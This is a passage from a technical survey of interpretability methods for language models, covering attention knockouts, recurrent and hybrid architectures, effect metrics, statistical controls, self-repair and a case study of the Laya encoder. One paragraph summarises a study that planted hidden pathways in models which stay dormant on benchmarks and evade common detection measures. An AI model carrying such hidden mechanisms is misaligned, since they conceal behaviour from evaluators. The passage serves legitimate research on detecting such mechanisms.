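Suppose the trace contains "19", and the model gives "19" a probability of 0.6, "20" a probability of 0.3 and all other tokens together 0.1. If removing a step swaps the 0.3 and the 0.1, AttriCoT records no change because "19" still has 0.6. The KL divergence is 0.22, counting the other tokens as one group. It reflects the change in the alternatives, but it doesn't show whether a step made "19" more or less likely.

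The paper compared the two measures on four models and five datasets. It ranked the earlier units with each measure, deleted up to the top 20 percent, and measured how far the log-probability of the later text fell. AttriCoT did better than the KL measure in 19 of the 20 combinations. The test favors AttriCoT, because it measures the same quantity that AttriCoT uses for its ranking. The paper's reimplementation of the KL method also deleted text instead of masking attention, so the comparison does not show whether deletion is better than masking.

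Both methods can miss redundant steps, such as two sentences that give the same intermediate result. Deleting both sentences at once can reveal the redundancy, but a linear model cannot properly represent a case where either sentence is enough.

AttriCoT also found that the prompt's importance relative to earlier reasoning was high at the start of the output, fell, and usually rose again between about 50 and 80 percent of the way through. The researchers suggest the models were then checking their answer against the question, but have not confirmed this. A mask that covers only the first part of the output could miss this later use of the prompt.

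### Running states instead of attention edges

Some newer models replace all or most of their attention layers with recurrent ones, which process the text in order and keep a running state of fixed size. In a state-space layer, the kind that Mamba models use, the state h and the output y at token t are

h_t = A_t h_(t−1) + B_t x_t

y_t = C_t h_t

where x_t is the input for that token and A_t determines how much of the old state remains. All earlier tokens reach token t through the single state h_(t−1), so the layer contains no separate edge to cut. But writing out the recurrence gives a sum over tokens:

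y_t = Σ_(s≤t) C_t (A_t ⋯ A_(s+1)) B_s x_s

The factor before x_s resembles an attention weight, and an experimenter can set it to zero for chosen pairs of tokens. There is no softmax, so zeroing one factor doesn't change the others.

This still leaves a trace of the source, because each token both adds its own information to the state and reduces what was there before. *Sightline* (2026) derives the two effects separately for Mamba-2. Suppose the state is 10, and the source token halves it and adds 2, which gives 7. Setting the source's factor to zero removes only the added 2 and gives 5, but without the source the state would still be 10. A token can even erase the state without any later token reading that token's content. In attention, by contrast, a token with a very small weight can have only a very small effect on that layer's output.

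Sen Sharma, Atkinson and Bau (2024), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba*, ran into another difficulty with Mamba-2.8b. Before each layer updates its state, a short convolution mixes each token with the three before it. The inputs of the three tokens after the source therefore also contain its information, which a nonlinear function combines with theirs. The researchers could subtract exactly what the source contributed directly to a later token, but not what came through these neighbours. When they subtracted only the direct contribution, the model could often still use information from the source in copying and factual recall.

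Sen Sharma and colleagues replaced the source token's input with an average over 10,000 tokens of Wikipedia text. This stops the source token's information from reaching any later token, including those that might relay it. They tested 700 facts, blocking tokens in windows of ten layers. Blocking the words outside the subject in the early-middle layers lowered the probability of the answer by up to 50 percent. Blocking the subject lowered it in the early layers and again in layers 43 to 48. These results resemble what Geva and colleagues found in transformers, but Sen Sharma and colleagues could not tell whether the last position got the information directly from the subject.

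Endy, Grosbard and colleagues (2025), in *Mamba Knockout for Unraveling Factual Information Flow*, returned to individual pairs of tokens and set the corresponding factors to zero. They tested Mamba-1, Mamba-2, Falcon-Mamba and GPT-2 on 672 facts that all the models completed correctly, using windows of nine layers. In every model, cutting the link from the subject to the last position in the later-middle layers clearly lowered the probability of the answer. The other links differed:

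- GPT-2 relied on the words that specify the relation in very early layers, and the Mamba models in later ones.
- Cutting off the first token did considerable harm in GPT-2 but not in the Mamba models, which seem to have no comparable attention sink.
- In Mamba-1, stopping the last token from using its own input in the last nine layers raised the probability of the correct answer to almost 1, whatever it had been before. Endy and colleagues have no explanation for this.

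The last result suggests that the intervention can do more than remove information, so effect sizes in the final layers may be unreliable. The method also leaves the convolution in place. Endy and colleagues argue that their simple block works because it reproduces the pattern known from transformers. That match is good evidence for the large drops, but a small drop could still mean the subject's information got through in the neighbouring tokens.

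They also divided the state's features by how quickly they fade. Blocking only the slowest-fading third between the subject and the last position had nearly the same effect as blocking all of them, while blocking the fastest-fading third had little or no effect. The slow-fading features are therefore the first to check when a context is far from the answer.

### Models that combine attention and recurrence

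Many recent models combine attention and recurrent layers. *What Attention Recalls and Recurrence Controls in Hybrid Language Models* (2026) describes three arrangements. Jamba alternates between the two, Qwen3.5 has three recurrent layers for each attention layer, and Falcon-H1 runs both side by side in each block.

The same study tested attention and recurrence separately by letting a model read the context, then continuing with the question after resetting either the attention cache or the recurrent state and keeping the other. It concludes that the model cannot use the recurrent state to look up particular items. An attention mask may therefore remove most of the context's effect when the answer is a specific detail from a document. The mask is a less reliable test for influences such as topic or style, which a compressed state could carry more easily.

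Resetting the state can also fully separate later tokens from the context. Just before the context begins, the experimenter saves every layer's recurrent state and the last few inputs to its convolution. After the context, the model continues from these saved values, with attention to the context masked as usual. Later tokens then depend only on the text outside the context and on the position numbers, by the same induction over layers as for a standard transformer. Resetting the state also removes the context's effect on the fading of older information, which setting individual factors to zero does not.

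An experimenter who blocks attention in only some layers has to allow for information that an earlier attention layer has already fetched. *Contextual Representation Flow Across Depth in State-Space and Transformer Architectures* (2025) gives a condition under which this information survives the recurrent layers that follow. If two runs differ only in one attention update, and each recurrent layer can add or remove at most a fraction s of the difference between them, then after k layers the difference is between (1 − s)^k and (1 + s)^k times its original size. For s = 0.1 and three layers, that is 73 to 133 percent. For s = 0.9 and three layers, the lower limit is only 0.1 percent, so almost all of the difference could be lost.

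The width of a sliding window of layers also matters more here. In a model with one attention layer in every four, a window of five layers contains one or two of them, and the measured effect may rise and fall for that reason alone. A window of four avoids this because it always contains exactly one. *Attention, Dynamic Wave and Hybrid Sequence Mixers in Language Models* (2026) mentions a large model with one standard attention layer after every seven layers of linear attention, a recurrent variant, so a window of eight would suit that model.

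### Sliding-window attention

In sliding-window attention, each token can read only a fixed number of the tokens before it. Some models use it in every layer, some alternate it with full attention, and others combine it with state-space layers, as *Priming* (2026) describes. It is unrelated to the sliding windows of layers in a blocking test, which limit depth rather than distance.

If each token can read only the previous 1,024 tokens, information from a token 5,000 positions back needs at least five jumps, each in a different layer, to reach the answer position. Blocking the answer position from reading that token directly changes nothing, because the model's own mask already blocks it, so the null result does not show whether the context matters. If the model also has some full-attention layers, direct reads over that distance can happen only in those layers.

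Full separation still works, and it requires blocking fewer edges in a model with only sliding-window layers. Only the 1,024 tokens after a document can attend to any part of it, so blocking their attention to the document keeps its information from reaching any later text. The first relay outside the document must also be one of these tokens, so a search for relays can start there.

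## Measuring the effect and ruling out false results

An effect can look large, small or absent depending on the metric used to compare the normal and blocked runs. The comparison also needs controls, because a block can disrupt the model in ways unrelated to the context it hides, and later layers can compensate for what it removed.

### What each measure hides

Suppose a question has only two possible answers, and blocking the context lowers the right answer's logit by 2 relative to the wrong answer's. The table shows this change for three items. In the normal run, the right answer's logit is 6 higher than the wrong answer's in the first item, 1 higher in the second and 3 lower in the third.

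| Measure | Leads by 6 | Leads by 1 | Trails by 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the right answer | 99.8% → 98.2% | 73.1% → 26.9% | 4.7% → 0.7% |
| Accuracy | Still right | Right → wrong | Still wrong |
| Relative change in probability | −1.6% | −63% | −86% |
| Change in log-probability | −0.02 | −1.00 | −1.96 |
| Relative change in log-probability | −633% | −319% | −64% |
| Change in logit difference | −2 | −2 | −2 |
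| KL divergence | 0.01 | 0.46 | 0.05 |

Accuracy changes only for the second item. The relative change in probability makes the effect look largest where the model was least confident. *A Systematic Study of Small Language Models on Abstract Reasoning Tasks* uses the relative change in log-probability, which ranks the items in the opposite order. So neither percentage can be compared across models that differ in confidence.

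*How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024), a guide to experiments that copy hidden states between runs, gives a similar warning about probabilities. A component that adds 2 to a logit may raise the probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the baseline. The guide recommends exploring with continuous measures that are linear in the logits. It describes accuracy as a good fit for confirming a result, since it often matters most whether the model gets the question right.

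The choice of measure can also change where an effect seems to be. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) patched MLP outputs in GPT-2 XL and calculated a ratio of how much the subject's last token stood out. With one way of corrupting the prompt, the ratio was 4.33 for probability and 1.22 for logit difference. With another, the ratios were 1.74 and 0.77. The paper also warns that probability can fail to reveal components that work against the right answer, because a probability already near zero has little room to fall.

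The logit difference covers only two tokens, so it can miss changes elsewhere in the output. If a block makes the model answer with a line break, both answers may lose 5 logits relative to the line break while the difference between them stays the same. The log-probability of the right answer would reveal this, but it can't show whether the lost probability went to the answer the model would give without the context or to nonsense. KL divergence covers all tokens, but even an irrelevant block gives a small positive value, so an average KL above zero means little without the KL from a control block for comparison.

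The logit difference is a good main measure for most tests, as it was for contexts that contradict the model's knowledge, if the experimenter decides in advance which wrong answer to compare against and also reports log-probability and accuracy. If the answers have several tokens, the experimenter can use the difference between their total log-probabilities instead.

It also helps to check that the effect is specific to the chosen pair of answers. Zhou and colleagues did this for their measure of how sensitive a model was to negation. They replaced each prompt's two answer tokens with random ones, recalculated the average, and repeated this 500 times per model. The empirical p-value was below 0.002 in every model. If blocking attention shifts random pairs as much as the chosen pair, it has probably disturbed the logits in general.

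### Matched controls

Four kinds of control help to separate the effect of hiding a context from the effect of blocking attention at all.

| Control | What it helps to rule out | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Hide a random span of equal size | Harm from hiding any text of that length | The span may have received much less attention |
| Block the same edges for an irrelevant source | Harm from interfering with those readers and heads | The irrelevant source may differ in other ways |
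| Block other edges in the same layers | Harm from disturbing those layers | The other edges may matter less to any task |
| Run a task that should survive the block | General damage to the model | An easy task may survive damage that ruins a hard one |

The control span should match the tested span in length, but length alone does not determine a mask's effect, as the comparison of 65 text tokens with 2,300 image tokens showed. The immediate effect of a mask grows with the attention weight it removes, so the control span should also receive a similar total weight from the receiver in the same layers. Neither span should contain the first token of the prompt.

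*Deneb-Vritra* uses the third kind of control. It studies decisions between options that each have a marker token, a name and a description. It blocks ten kinds of edges, including those from a marker to its own description, to the other options and to the question. If the decision changes only when one particular kind of edge is blocked, a general disturbance of the layer is unlikely to be the cause.

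*Cultural Binding Heads in Language Models* combines several controls. One of its questions asks which of two equally experienced presenters a festival should choose to speak on Feng Shui: a Chinese person, a Caucasian American, or either. The study looked for heads that link the cultural item to the related identity. It used 847 pairs of prompts covering 66 items. In the second prompt of each pair, an unrelated identity replaced the related one. The score for each prompt was

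S = log [P(either) / (P(a) + P(b))]

where a and b are the two people. The size of the average difference in S between the paired prompts gave the "binding strength".

The researchers then blocked the related identity from reading the item in two or three selected heads per model. As a control, they blocked the unrelated identity from reading the item in the same heads. They also blocked the related identity from reading the item in randomly chosen heads from the same layers, 100 times per model. The table shows the change in binding strength for the four instruction-tuned models.

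| Model | Related identity blocked | Unrelated identity blocked | Random heads (mean ± standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | −23.5% | +5.8% | −0.2 ± 1.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −16.4% | +5.9% | 0.0 ± 0.7% |
| Gemma-2-9B | −13.2% | +5.6% | +0.2 ± 1.0% |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | −12.3% | +5.3% | −0.2 ± 0.8% |

None of the 400 random trials matched the effect of the selected heads. Blocking the same heads in the base versions of the models lowered binding strength by 9 to 17 percent.

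The unrelated identity is a better control than random heads because it keeps the heads, the layers and the item the same. If the block had caused a general disturbance, binding strength should have fallen with this control too, but it rose slightly. The two blocks may still have removed different amounts of attention, because the study selected heads whose attention from the identities to the item distinguished the two prompts in a pair. Random heads may have attended little to the item even before the block. The paper also acknowledges some circularity, since it selected and tested the heads on the same distinction.

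Neutral questions, which have no cultural association, served as a control because blocking the heads should not lower accuracy on them. With the heads blocked, accuracy rose by 0.1 to 1.2 points on the neutral questions and fell by 2.2 to 4.5 points on the cultural ones. This makes it less likely that blocking damaged the models in general, but "either" was the correct answer to every neutral question and also the models' usual choice, so even a somewhat damaged model might have done well on them.

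Many of the 847 pairs shared an item, so treating them as independent would have exaggerated the evidence. The researchers instead averaged the results for each item and tested the 66 averages. They also used the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure to correct for testing eight models. It limits the expected share of false findings among the significant results to 5 percent. The procedure sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest, finds the last one that is no larger than 0.05 × rank/m, and counts that result and all those before it as significant. With eight tests, the thresholds run from 0.00625 to 0.05.

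Layer curves also need a correction for multiple testing. If a block has no effect in any of 32 windows, testing each at the 5 percent level still gives 1.6 false positives on average. Overlapping windows share many edges, so a chance result can show up in several neighbouring windows and look like a real peak. Testing the peak on new items is a good safeguard.

### A worked example with 300 items

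Suppose a model answers 240 of 300 questions correctly in the normal run and 222 in the blocked run. Accuracy falls from 80 to 74 percent, but the totals do not show how many individual answers changed.

| | Right when blocked | Wrong when blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Right in the normal run | 216 | 24 |
| Wrong in the normal run | 6 | 54 |

The block lost 24 correct answers and gained 6. With l for losses, g for gains and n for the number of items, the change and its standard error are

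change = (g − l)/n = −0.060

standard error = √(l + g − (l − g)²/n) / n = 0.018

Adding and subtracting 1.96 standard errors gives a 95 percent interval of about −9.5 to −2.5 percentage points.

The exact McNemar test uses only the 30 items that changed. If the block made losses and gains equally likely, the probability of 6 or fewer gains among these items would be about 0.0007. Doubling this to allow for an equally extreme result in the other direction gives p = 0.0014.

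Treating the two runs as separate groups of 300 questions would give an interval of −12.7 to +0.7 points and a p-value of about 0.08. The paired test is more precise because it removes the variation due to question difficulty.

The number of answers that change matters as well as the net change in accuracy. With 60 losses and 42 gains, accuracy would still fall by 6 points, but the interval would be −12.6 to +0.6 and p would be about 0.09. It would be wrong to conclude that the block did little, because it would have changed whether the model was right on about a third of the questions. If repeating the normal run changes only a few answers, most of those 102 changes must come from the block.

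The block on the context needs to be compared directly with the control block, because one effect can be significant and the other not even when the two are nearly the same size. The same McNemar test works here, with the control run in place of the normal run.

For a continuous measure such as the logit difference, bootstrapping can give the interval by drawing 300 items at random with replacement, averaging their effects, and repeating this many times. The middle 95 percent of the averages form the interval. Huynh and colleagues used 10,000 resamples for their knockouts. If several questions use the same document, each resample should draw documents rather than individual questions.

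### Stating a bound when nothing seems to change

With only 50 questions, 4 losses and 1 gain would give the same 6-point fall in accuracy, but the fall would not be significant (exact p = 0.375), and the interval would run from −14.6 to +2.6 points. A large p-value like this may simply mean that the test was too small, since the data would still be compatible with a loss of 14 points.

A confidence interval is more informative than a p-value alone. Suppose a block on 300 items turns 8 right answers wrong and 6 wrong answers right, with p = 0.79. A useful report would be: "Blocking the answer position from reading the document in layers 10 to 19 changed accuracy by −0.7 points (95 percent interval −3.1 to +1.8)." A loss much larger than 3 points is therefore unlikely for these items and this block.

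To claim that an effect is negligible, the experimenter has to set a margin beforehand, which is the largest effect that would still count as negligible. A standard equivalence test at the 5 percent level checks whether the 90 percent confidence interval lies entirely within that margin on either side of zero. Here, the interval is −2.7 to +1.4 points, so the result passes with a margin of 5 points but fails with a margin of 2.

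The margin also determines how many items the test needs. The 95 percent interval extends roughly 1.96 × √(c/n) to either side, where c is the share of items that change between right and wrong and n is the number of items. If 10 percent change, an interval of ±2 points requires about 960 items. Even if a block loses none of 240 correct answers, the true rate of loss could be as high as about 1.2 percent.

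Blocking attention can shift the logits even when a tight bound shows that accuracy barely changed. In the first item of the opening table, the block reduced the logit difference by 2 without changing the answer, and a dataset full of such items would show no loss of accuracy. The report should therefore also give an interval for the logit difference. Positive and negative effects can cancel out to an average near zero, so the spread across items is worth checking too.

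### Influence that a block can miss

Even a precise null result applies only to the blocked edges, so the next step is to block every path between the two groups, including indirect paths through other tokens, in all layers. If this changes the output and the smaller block did not, the information passed through other tokens or through a layer the smaller block left open. If the output still doesn't change, the model may have learned the answer in training.

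Self-repair is harder to detect. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied it in Chinchilla 7B, a 32-layer model, with 1,209 factual prompts. For each attention layer, they measured the direct effect, or what the layer's output directly adds to the logit of the predicted token. They then replaced this output with the layer's output from other prompts, recomputed the later layers, and measured the total effect on the logit.

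For most prompts and layers, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, even though the total effect also includes later layers losing an input they might need. In one example, replacing the output of attention layer 18 made attention layer 20 contribute more. Late MLPs, which often reduce the logit of the most likely token, also reduced it less. In the middle layers, these two responses together restored about 70 percent of the lost logit. This self-repair occurred even though the model was trained without dropout, a method that randomly switches off parts of a network during training, which other researchers had suspected was the cause.

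*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) tested individual heads from several model families on ordinary text. If a head directly adds 0.5 to a logit but removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the paper counts the difference of 0.3 as self-repair. Repair was usually incomplete, but it varied greatly from token to token and sometimes more than made up for the loss.

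Part of the cause was normalisation. Removing a head's output often makes the final hidden state shorter, and the last normalisation step then scales up everything that remains. With S and S′ for the scaling factors before and after the removal, and D for the change in the head's direct effect, the logit changes by

(S/S′ − 1) × logit + (S/S′) × D

Suppose the original logit is 20, the ratio S/S′ is 1.02 and D is −0.5. The logit then changes by 0.40 − 0.51 = −0.11, so most of the loss disappears without any later head or MLP compensating. Rushing and Nanda roughly estimate that normalisation offsets around 30 percent of a head's direct effect on average.

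They traced another part to a few MLP neurons that normally cancel some of the head's output. If a head adds 1 to a logit and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7, removing the head also removes the subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.3. This small effect correctly measures how much the output depends on the head, but it understates how much the head writes and can wrongly suggest that the model doesn't normally use it.

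More recent work suggests that layers often respond to each other in this way. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (*LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, 2026) found that adjacent layers partly reversed each other's contributions in five of seven model families. When they removed a layer's contribution from the input to the next layer, the next layer's output often shifted towards the missing contribution. They caution that such a large change creates states that do not occur in normal use, and that other self-repair mechanisms may be responsible. Still, the result is a good reason not to rely on blocking attention at a single layer.

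These studies removed the outputs of heads or layers, whereas a context test blocks particular attention edges. With a partial block, later layers can repair the loss by attending to the context themselves. After full separation, they have only other text and stored knowledge, so they cannot recover an invented detail that appeared only in the context. Full separation with invented facts is therefore the strongest check for repair.

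For a partial block, the experimenter can compare the direct effects of later layers in the normal and blocked runs. An increase in the blocked run suggests repair. Holding the later layers' outputs at their normal values prevents repair, but it combines outputs from two runs and may create states the model would not normally reach. Repair may be less of a problem for some ways of reading a context. Rushing and Nanda mention anecdotally that induction heads did not seem to be repaired.

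Models can also recover from damage to the context itself. In *Spontaneous Context Restoration*, Garg and Beck (2026) corrupted parts of prompts without changing the correct answer. They trained two small attention-only models on intact number sequences and tested them on sequences with missing or replaced numbers. They also tested five pretrained models of 1 to 32 billion parameters on language tasks with words deleted, replaced or misspelled, or with irrelevant sentences added.

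Researchers traced the recovery by copying clean hidden states into the corrupted run. In the first layer of the larger attention-only model, the effect per position was about 20 times as large at corrupted positions as at clean ones. By the fourth or fifth layer, clean positions had the larger effect, and in later layers the effect was concentrated at the position that predicts the answer. The pretrained models showed the same general pattern.

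Switching off four, six or all eight heads in one layer of the attention-only model left accuracy close to normal on average across the layers tested. That average could hide a single layer that matters a great deal. Garg and Beck distinguish this recovery from self-repair because the damage is in the input rather than inside the model.

In a context test, corrupting or hiding a few words may have no effect because the rest of the text supplies the same information. Hiding more and more of the context can reveal this redundancy, but it cannot always separate the effect of redundancy from that of stored knowledge, which may also have helped the pretrained models.

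### Harm caused by the block itself

A block can also lower performance when the model did not need the blocked information. One reason is that the block creates hidden states unlike any from training. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) found that many kinds of intervention push hidden states outside their natural range. Such shifts can be harmless, or they can activate behaviour that plays no part in the model's normal processing.

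Measuring how unusual a model's internal states are may not show whether an intervention worked through a normally inactive pathway. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu (2026) planted hidden pathways in models. These pathways stayed inactive on every benchmark prompt but could respond to interventions. Two common measures of distance from normal states did poorly at identifying the interventions that succeeded through a planted pathway. On one task, they did worse than chance in every model. Checking whether individual units were active outside their normal range worked much better, provided the pathway showed up in individual units.

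Liu found almost no sign of this problem in unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, where at most 0.8 percent of successful interventions relied on such unusual activity. But these interventions replaced hidden states, so the figure may not apply to attention masks.

A practical way to distinguish lost information from disruption is to read the blocked model's wrong answers. If the model gives the answers it would give without the document, it has probably lost information. If it repeats words or ignores the format, the block has probably disrupted it. The block can also be compared with replacing the document with neutral text of equal length. If the block lowers performance much more than the replacement does, disruption may explain the difference.

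The renormalisation that Wahba and colleagues derived is a second possible cause of harm. Setting the receiver's weights on the source to zero after the softmax avoids this renormalisation. If the effect stays about the same, renormalisation is unlikely to explain it. If the effect disappears, the result is harder to interpret, because the remaining weights, which are not rescaled, can still contain some information about the source.

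### When the block removes an attention sink

The knockouts of the first token showed that blocking an attention sink can cause a large drop regardless of what the token is. The size of the effect depends partly on which tokens receive the freed attention.

*Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen* (Zhang, Martin and colleagues, 2026) studied this in ten vision-language models. In seven of them, a few image tokens received 24 to 81 percent of the attention paid to the image, regardless of the question. The keys of these tokens pointed in nearly the same direction as the key of the main text sink, which is usually the first token of the prompt.

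The researchers edited the image sinks' keys to remove this similarity but left their values unchanged. In four of the models, the freed attention went back to the text sink, whose share of the question's attention rose by 10 to 21 percentage points. Accuracy changed by at most three points, and the KL divergence for the first answer token was only about 0.001 to 0.004. The image sinks had contributed little because their value vectors were small. When the researchers redirected the freed attention to the rest of the image, accuracy stayed the same but the output changed more.

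The three Gemma-4 models behaved differently. Most of their layers use sliding-window attention, and in those layers the text sink was too far back for the question tokens to attend to. Image tokens served as sinks there instead, but their value vectors were of ordinary size, so the model also used their content. Editing their keys changed the output much more, with a KL divergence of up to 0.53. Blocking the whole image in such a model therefore removes both the picture's content and the local sinks.

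Leaving the first token readable usually protects the main text sink, but not any sinks inside the source. To find those, the experimenter can ask several unrelated questions about the same context and look for tokens that always receive a large share of the attention. The experimenter can then block only these tokens in one run and only the rest of the source in another. If blocking the sinks alone causes most of the drop, the original result is weak evidence that the model needed the rest of the context.

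Leaving a sink readable may let some of the context through, because a sink inside or after the context can contain information from it. To test for this with the equal-length swap, the experimenter hides everything in the source except the sinks, replaces the surrounding text, and checks whether the output changes. If it does, the sinks carry information about the context, and leaving them readable would make the context's influence look too small.

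## A complete study, from blocked edges to patched states

Khan, Akhil P and Shaik combined attention knockouts with several other tests in *Deneb-Vritra*, their November 2026 study of Laya, an encoder with 421 million parameters. Laya reads a text and a question and picks one of several options, each with a short name and a description. When an option's name and description conflict, Laya follows the name more often, and the researchers wanted to find where in the network it reads that name.

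### Names against descriptions

Laya is a typed decision model, which chooses among options the user supplies and generates no text. An option has a name and a description, as in "billing: invoices, payments and refunds". Users can put a rule in the description, such as which complaints to escalate, so the model should follow the description when it conflicts with the name. *Type-Safe Is Not Error-Free* (2026) first reported that such models often follow the name instead.

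Azizi, Baghaei Potraghloo and Pedram (2026), in *Labels Override Definitions in Jev-Style Typed Decision Models*, traced the problem to the names in the input. On three classification tasks, one Laya checkpoint scored about 85 percent with or without the descriptions, but only 14 percent when the names were paired with the wrong descriptions. Removing the names, without changing the weights, raised this to 81 percent. VON, a similar model, normally receives only the descriptions. When Azizi and colleagues added the names to its input, conflicts between names and descriptions lowered its accuracy from 85 to 23 percent. The names therefore cause the problem, but these experiments can't show which tokens and layers carry information from the names to the answer.

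Laya's input contains the question, then the options, then the text, with a marker token before each option's name. The sequence passes through 28 encoder layers with 16 heads each, then through two more transformer layers, called the option head. A small network turns the state at each marker into a score for that option.

The researchers made the names conflict with the descriptions by moving each name to the next option's description. Suppose the text is about a refund and the options are "billing", "technical" and "other". After the swap, "billing" comes before the description of technical problems, and "other" before the description of invoices and refunds. A model that follows the description picks "other", and one that follows the name picks "billing".

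The released version of Laya followed the name on 52.7 percent of 951 questions and the description on 29.8 percent. Fine-tuning it on 2,818 examples raised its accuracy with the original names from 69.9 to 86.4 percent, but it still followed the name in 58.8 percent of the conflicts. Most experiments used this fine-tuned model.

The researchers ran the interventions on a fixed sample of 320 questions, 80 from each of four sets of options: departments, topics, hardware failures and sentiments. They selected layers and heads using departments and topics, then tested the selection on failures and sentiments. The fine-tuned model's training examples covered all four sets, so to test a model on unfamiliar options, they trained another one without the failure and sentiment examples.

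On 48 inputs, the logits from the study's modified attention code differed from those of the original code by at most 0.00006, and the chosen option was always the same.

### Blocking what the markers read

The researchers blocked ten kinds of edges in four-layer windows, and also blocked some kinds in all 28 encoder layers. The table shows the main results as percentages, with layers counted from zero.

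| Blocked edges | Layers | Follows name, departments and topics | Follows name, failures and sentiments | Right with original names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 58.8 | 75.0 | 90.3 |
| Marker to own name | 12–15 | 48.1 | 65.0 | 90.6 |
| Marker to own name | 14–17 | 13.1 | 19.4 | 90.0 |
| Marker to own name | 16–19 | 11.2 | 18.8 | 90.0 |
| Marker to own name | 18–21 | 45.6 | 57.5 | 90.3 |
| Marker to own name | All | 5.6 | 1.9 | 90.6 |
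| Marker to own description | 14–17 | 81.9 | 90.6 | 88.4 |
| Marker to other options | 14–17 | 61.9 | 71.9 | 90.3 |
| Marker to question | 14–17 | 58.1 | 75.0 | 90.9 |
| Name to own description | All | 66.9 | 76.9 | 87.8 |
| Marker to text | All | 56.9 | 71.2 | 90.3 |

Across all 320 questions, blocking attention from the markers to their own names in layers 14 to 17 lowered name-following from 66.9 to 16.2 percent. In windows within the first eight layers, the same block changed the rate by at most 0.6 points. Blocking attention from the markers to their descriptions raised name-following, so the markers seem to receive information from both names and descriptions in layers 14 to 17, with the stronger influence determining which one the model follows. Blocking other edges changed the rate by at most 5.9 points in any four-layer window.

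Accuracy with the original names stayed at 90 percent, but this is a fairly weak control because the description supports the same answer, so the model can answer correctly without the name. Cases where the name and description conflict give better evidence that the block did not just damage the model. On failures and sentiments, blocking the names raised the share of answers that matched the right description from 23.1 to 77.5 percent, which general damage would be unlikely to do.

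The researchers also blocked one layer at a time and concluded that the markers read the name redundantly across several layers. But blocking layer 16 alone lowered name-following by 41.2 points, about four fifths of the effect of blocking the whole window. Most of the reading therefore seems to happen in layer 16, and the rest in nearby layers. This would also explain why blocking either of the two windows that contain layer 16 has about the same effect, while blocking the windows on either side has much less.

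The markers can still use names they read elsewhere if no other information competes with them. With all descriptions deleted, the fine-tuned model answered 83.8 percent of the 951 questions correctly. Blocking the names in layers 14 to 17 lowered accuracy to 61.5 percent, and blocking them in all encoder layers lowered it to 12.7 percent. Guessing would give about 25 percent, so the full block evidently hid the names.

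A model can still read names even if it rarely follows them. The researchers trained another version of Laya on additional examples with altered names, many of them moved to the wrong descriptions, so that only the descriptions were reliable. It followed the name in 11.2 percent of the 320 conflicts. When they blocked its markers from attending to the descriptions in layers 14 to 17, the rate rose to 55.9 percent. This version still read the names, but the descriptions normally outweighed them.

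### Patching states from one run into another

Blocking tests which edges a result needs. Activation patching can test which hidden states are enough to bring a result back. In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda describe the usual procedure, which takes three runs:

1. Run the model on a clean prompt and save its hidden states.
2. Run it on a corrupted prompt that leads to a different answer.
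3. Run it on the corrupted prompt again, but replace chosen states with the saved ones.

The share of the effect that the patch recovers is

restoration = (m_patched − m_corrupted) / (m_clean − m_corrupted)

where m is a measure such as the logit difference. Suppose the right option leads by 4 in the clean run, trails by 6 in the corrupted run and leads by 3 in the patched run. Restoration is then (3 + 6) / (4 + 6) = 0.9. A value of 0 means the patch did nothing, and 1 means it restored the clean result completely. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that values outside this range are possible, because a patch can overshoot the clean result or push the model in the opposite direction.

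Patching can also copy corrupted states into the clean run, which tests whether the clean states were necessary. Copying clean states into the corrupted run tests whether they are sufficient. *How to use and interpret activation patching* explains that neither property implies the other. If a model needs only one of two heads, corrupting either one leaves the answer unchanged, but restoring either one in the corrupted run recovers it. If the model needs both, corrupting either one breaks the answer, but restoring only one doesn't recover it. For this reason, *Localizing Circuits for Deductive Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models* (2026) scores sufficiency and necessity separately.

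Zhang and Nanda warn that the type of corruption can change the conclusion, just as the metric can. They corrupted the subjects of factual prompts in GPT-2 XL in two ways and then patched the MLPs. Adding random noise to the subject's embeddings produced a clear peak around layer 16. Replacing the subject with a similar one, such as "The Colosseum" for "The Eiffel Tower", produced hardly any peak.

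Zhang and Nanda suspect that adding noise disrupts the model's processing as well as removing information. In a task where GPT-2 Small had to complete a sentence with the right one of two names, a group of heads normally gave that name an average attention weight of 0.58. With noise added, the heads gave 0.26 to the right name and 0.21 to the wrong one. They recommend replacing tokens rather than adding noise where possible, and measuring the logit difference.

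The Laya study used replacement. The clean run had the original names, and the corrupted run had the swapped ones. The study measured the right option's lead over the highest-scoring wrong option. The table shows how much patching each layer's output restored that lead.

| Patched states | Option sets | 12 | 13 | 15 | 16 | 17 | 20 | 24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Markers | Departments and topics | 0.04 | 0.33 | 0.41 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
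| Markers | Failures and sentiments | 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.14 | 0.70 | 0.88 | 0.96 | 1.00 |
| Names | Departments and topics | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.56 | 0.41 | 0.17 | 0.00 |
| Names | Failures and sentiments | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.86 | 0.66 | 0.47 | 0.21 | 0.00 |

At layer 12, clean marker states restore almost none of the lead, because attention still carries information from the swapped names to the markers in the next few layers. Clean name states restore most of the lead for the same reason. From layer 16, clean marker states restore most of the lead, and by layer 24 the name states no longer matter. The information moves from the names to the markers in roughly the layers where blocking had its effect.

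The agreement is valuable because the two methods have different weaknesses. A block can change the answer by disrupting the model, whereas each patched state comes from an ordinary run. But patching can't identify which edges carried the information, because a marker state at layer 16 already includes everything that earlier layers added to it. Full restoration at layer 24 is unsurprising because the model computes its scores from the markers, so the useful evidence is the depth at which restoration rises.

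Patching traces only the difference between the two runs. Clean states of the description, question and text tokens restored at most 0.05 at any layer. The words in these tokens are the same in both runs, so the result shows only that the tokens do not pass on the effect of the swapped names. The model may still use them in other ways. The names could be patched only in the 86 percent of options where the old and new names had the same number of tokens, which may be why early name patches restore less than 1.

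### Attention weights, single heads and probes

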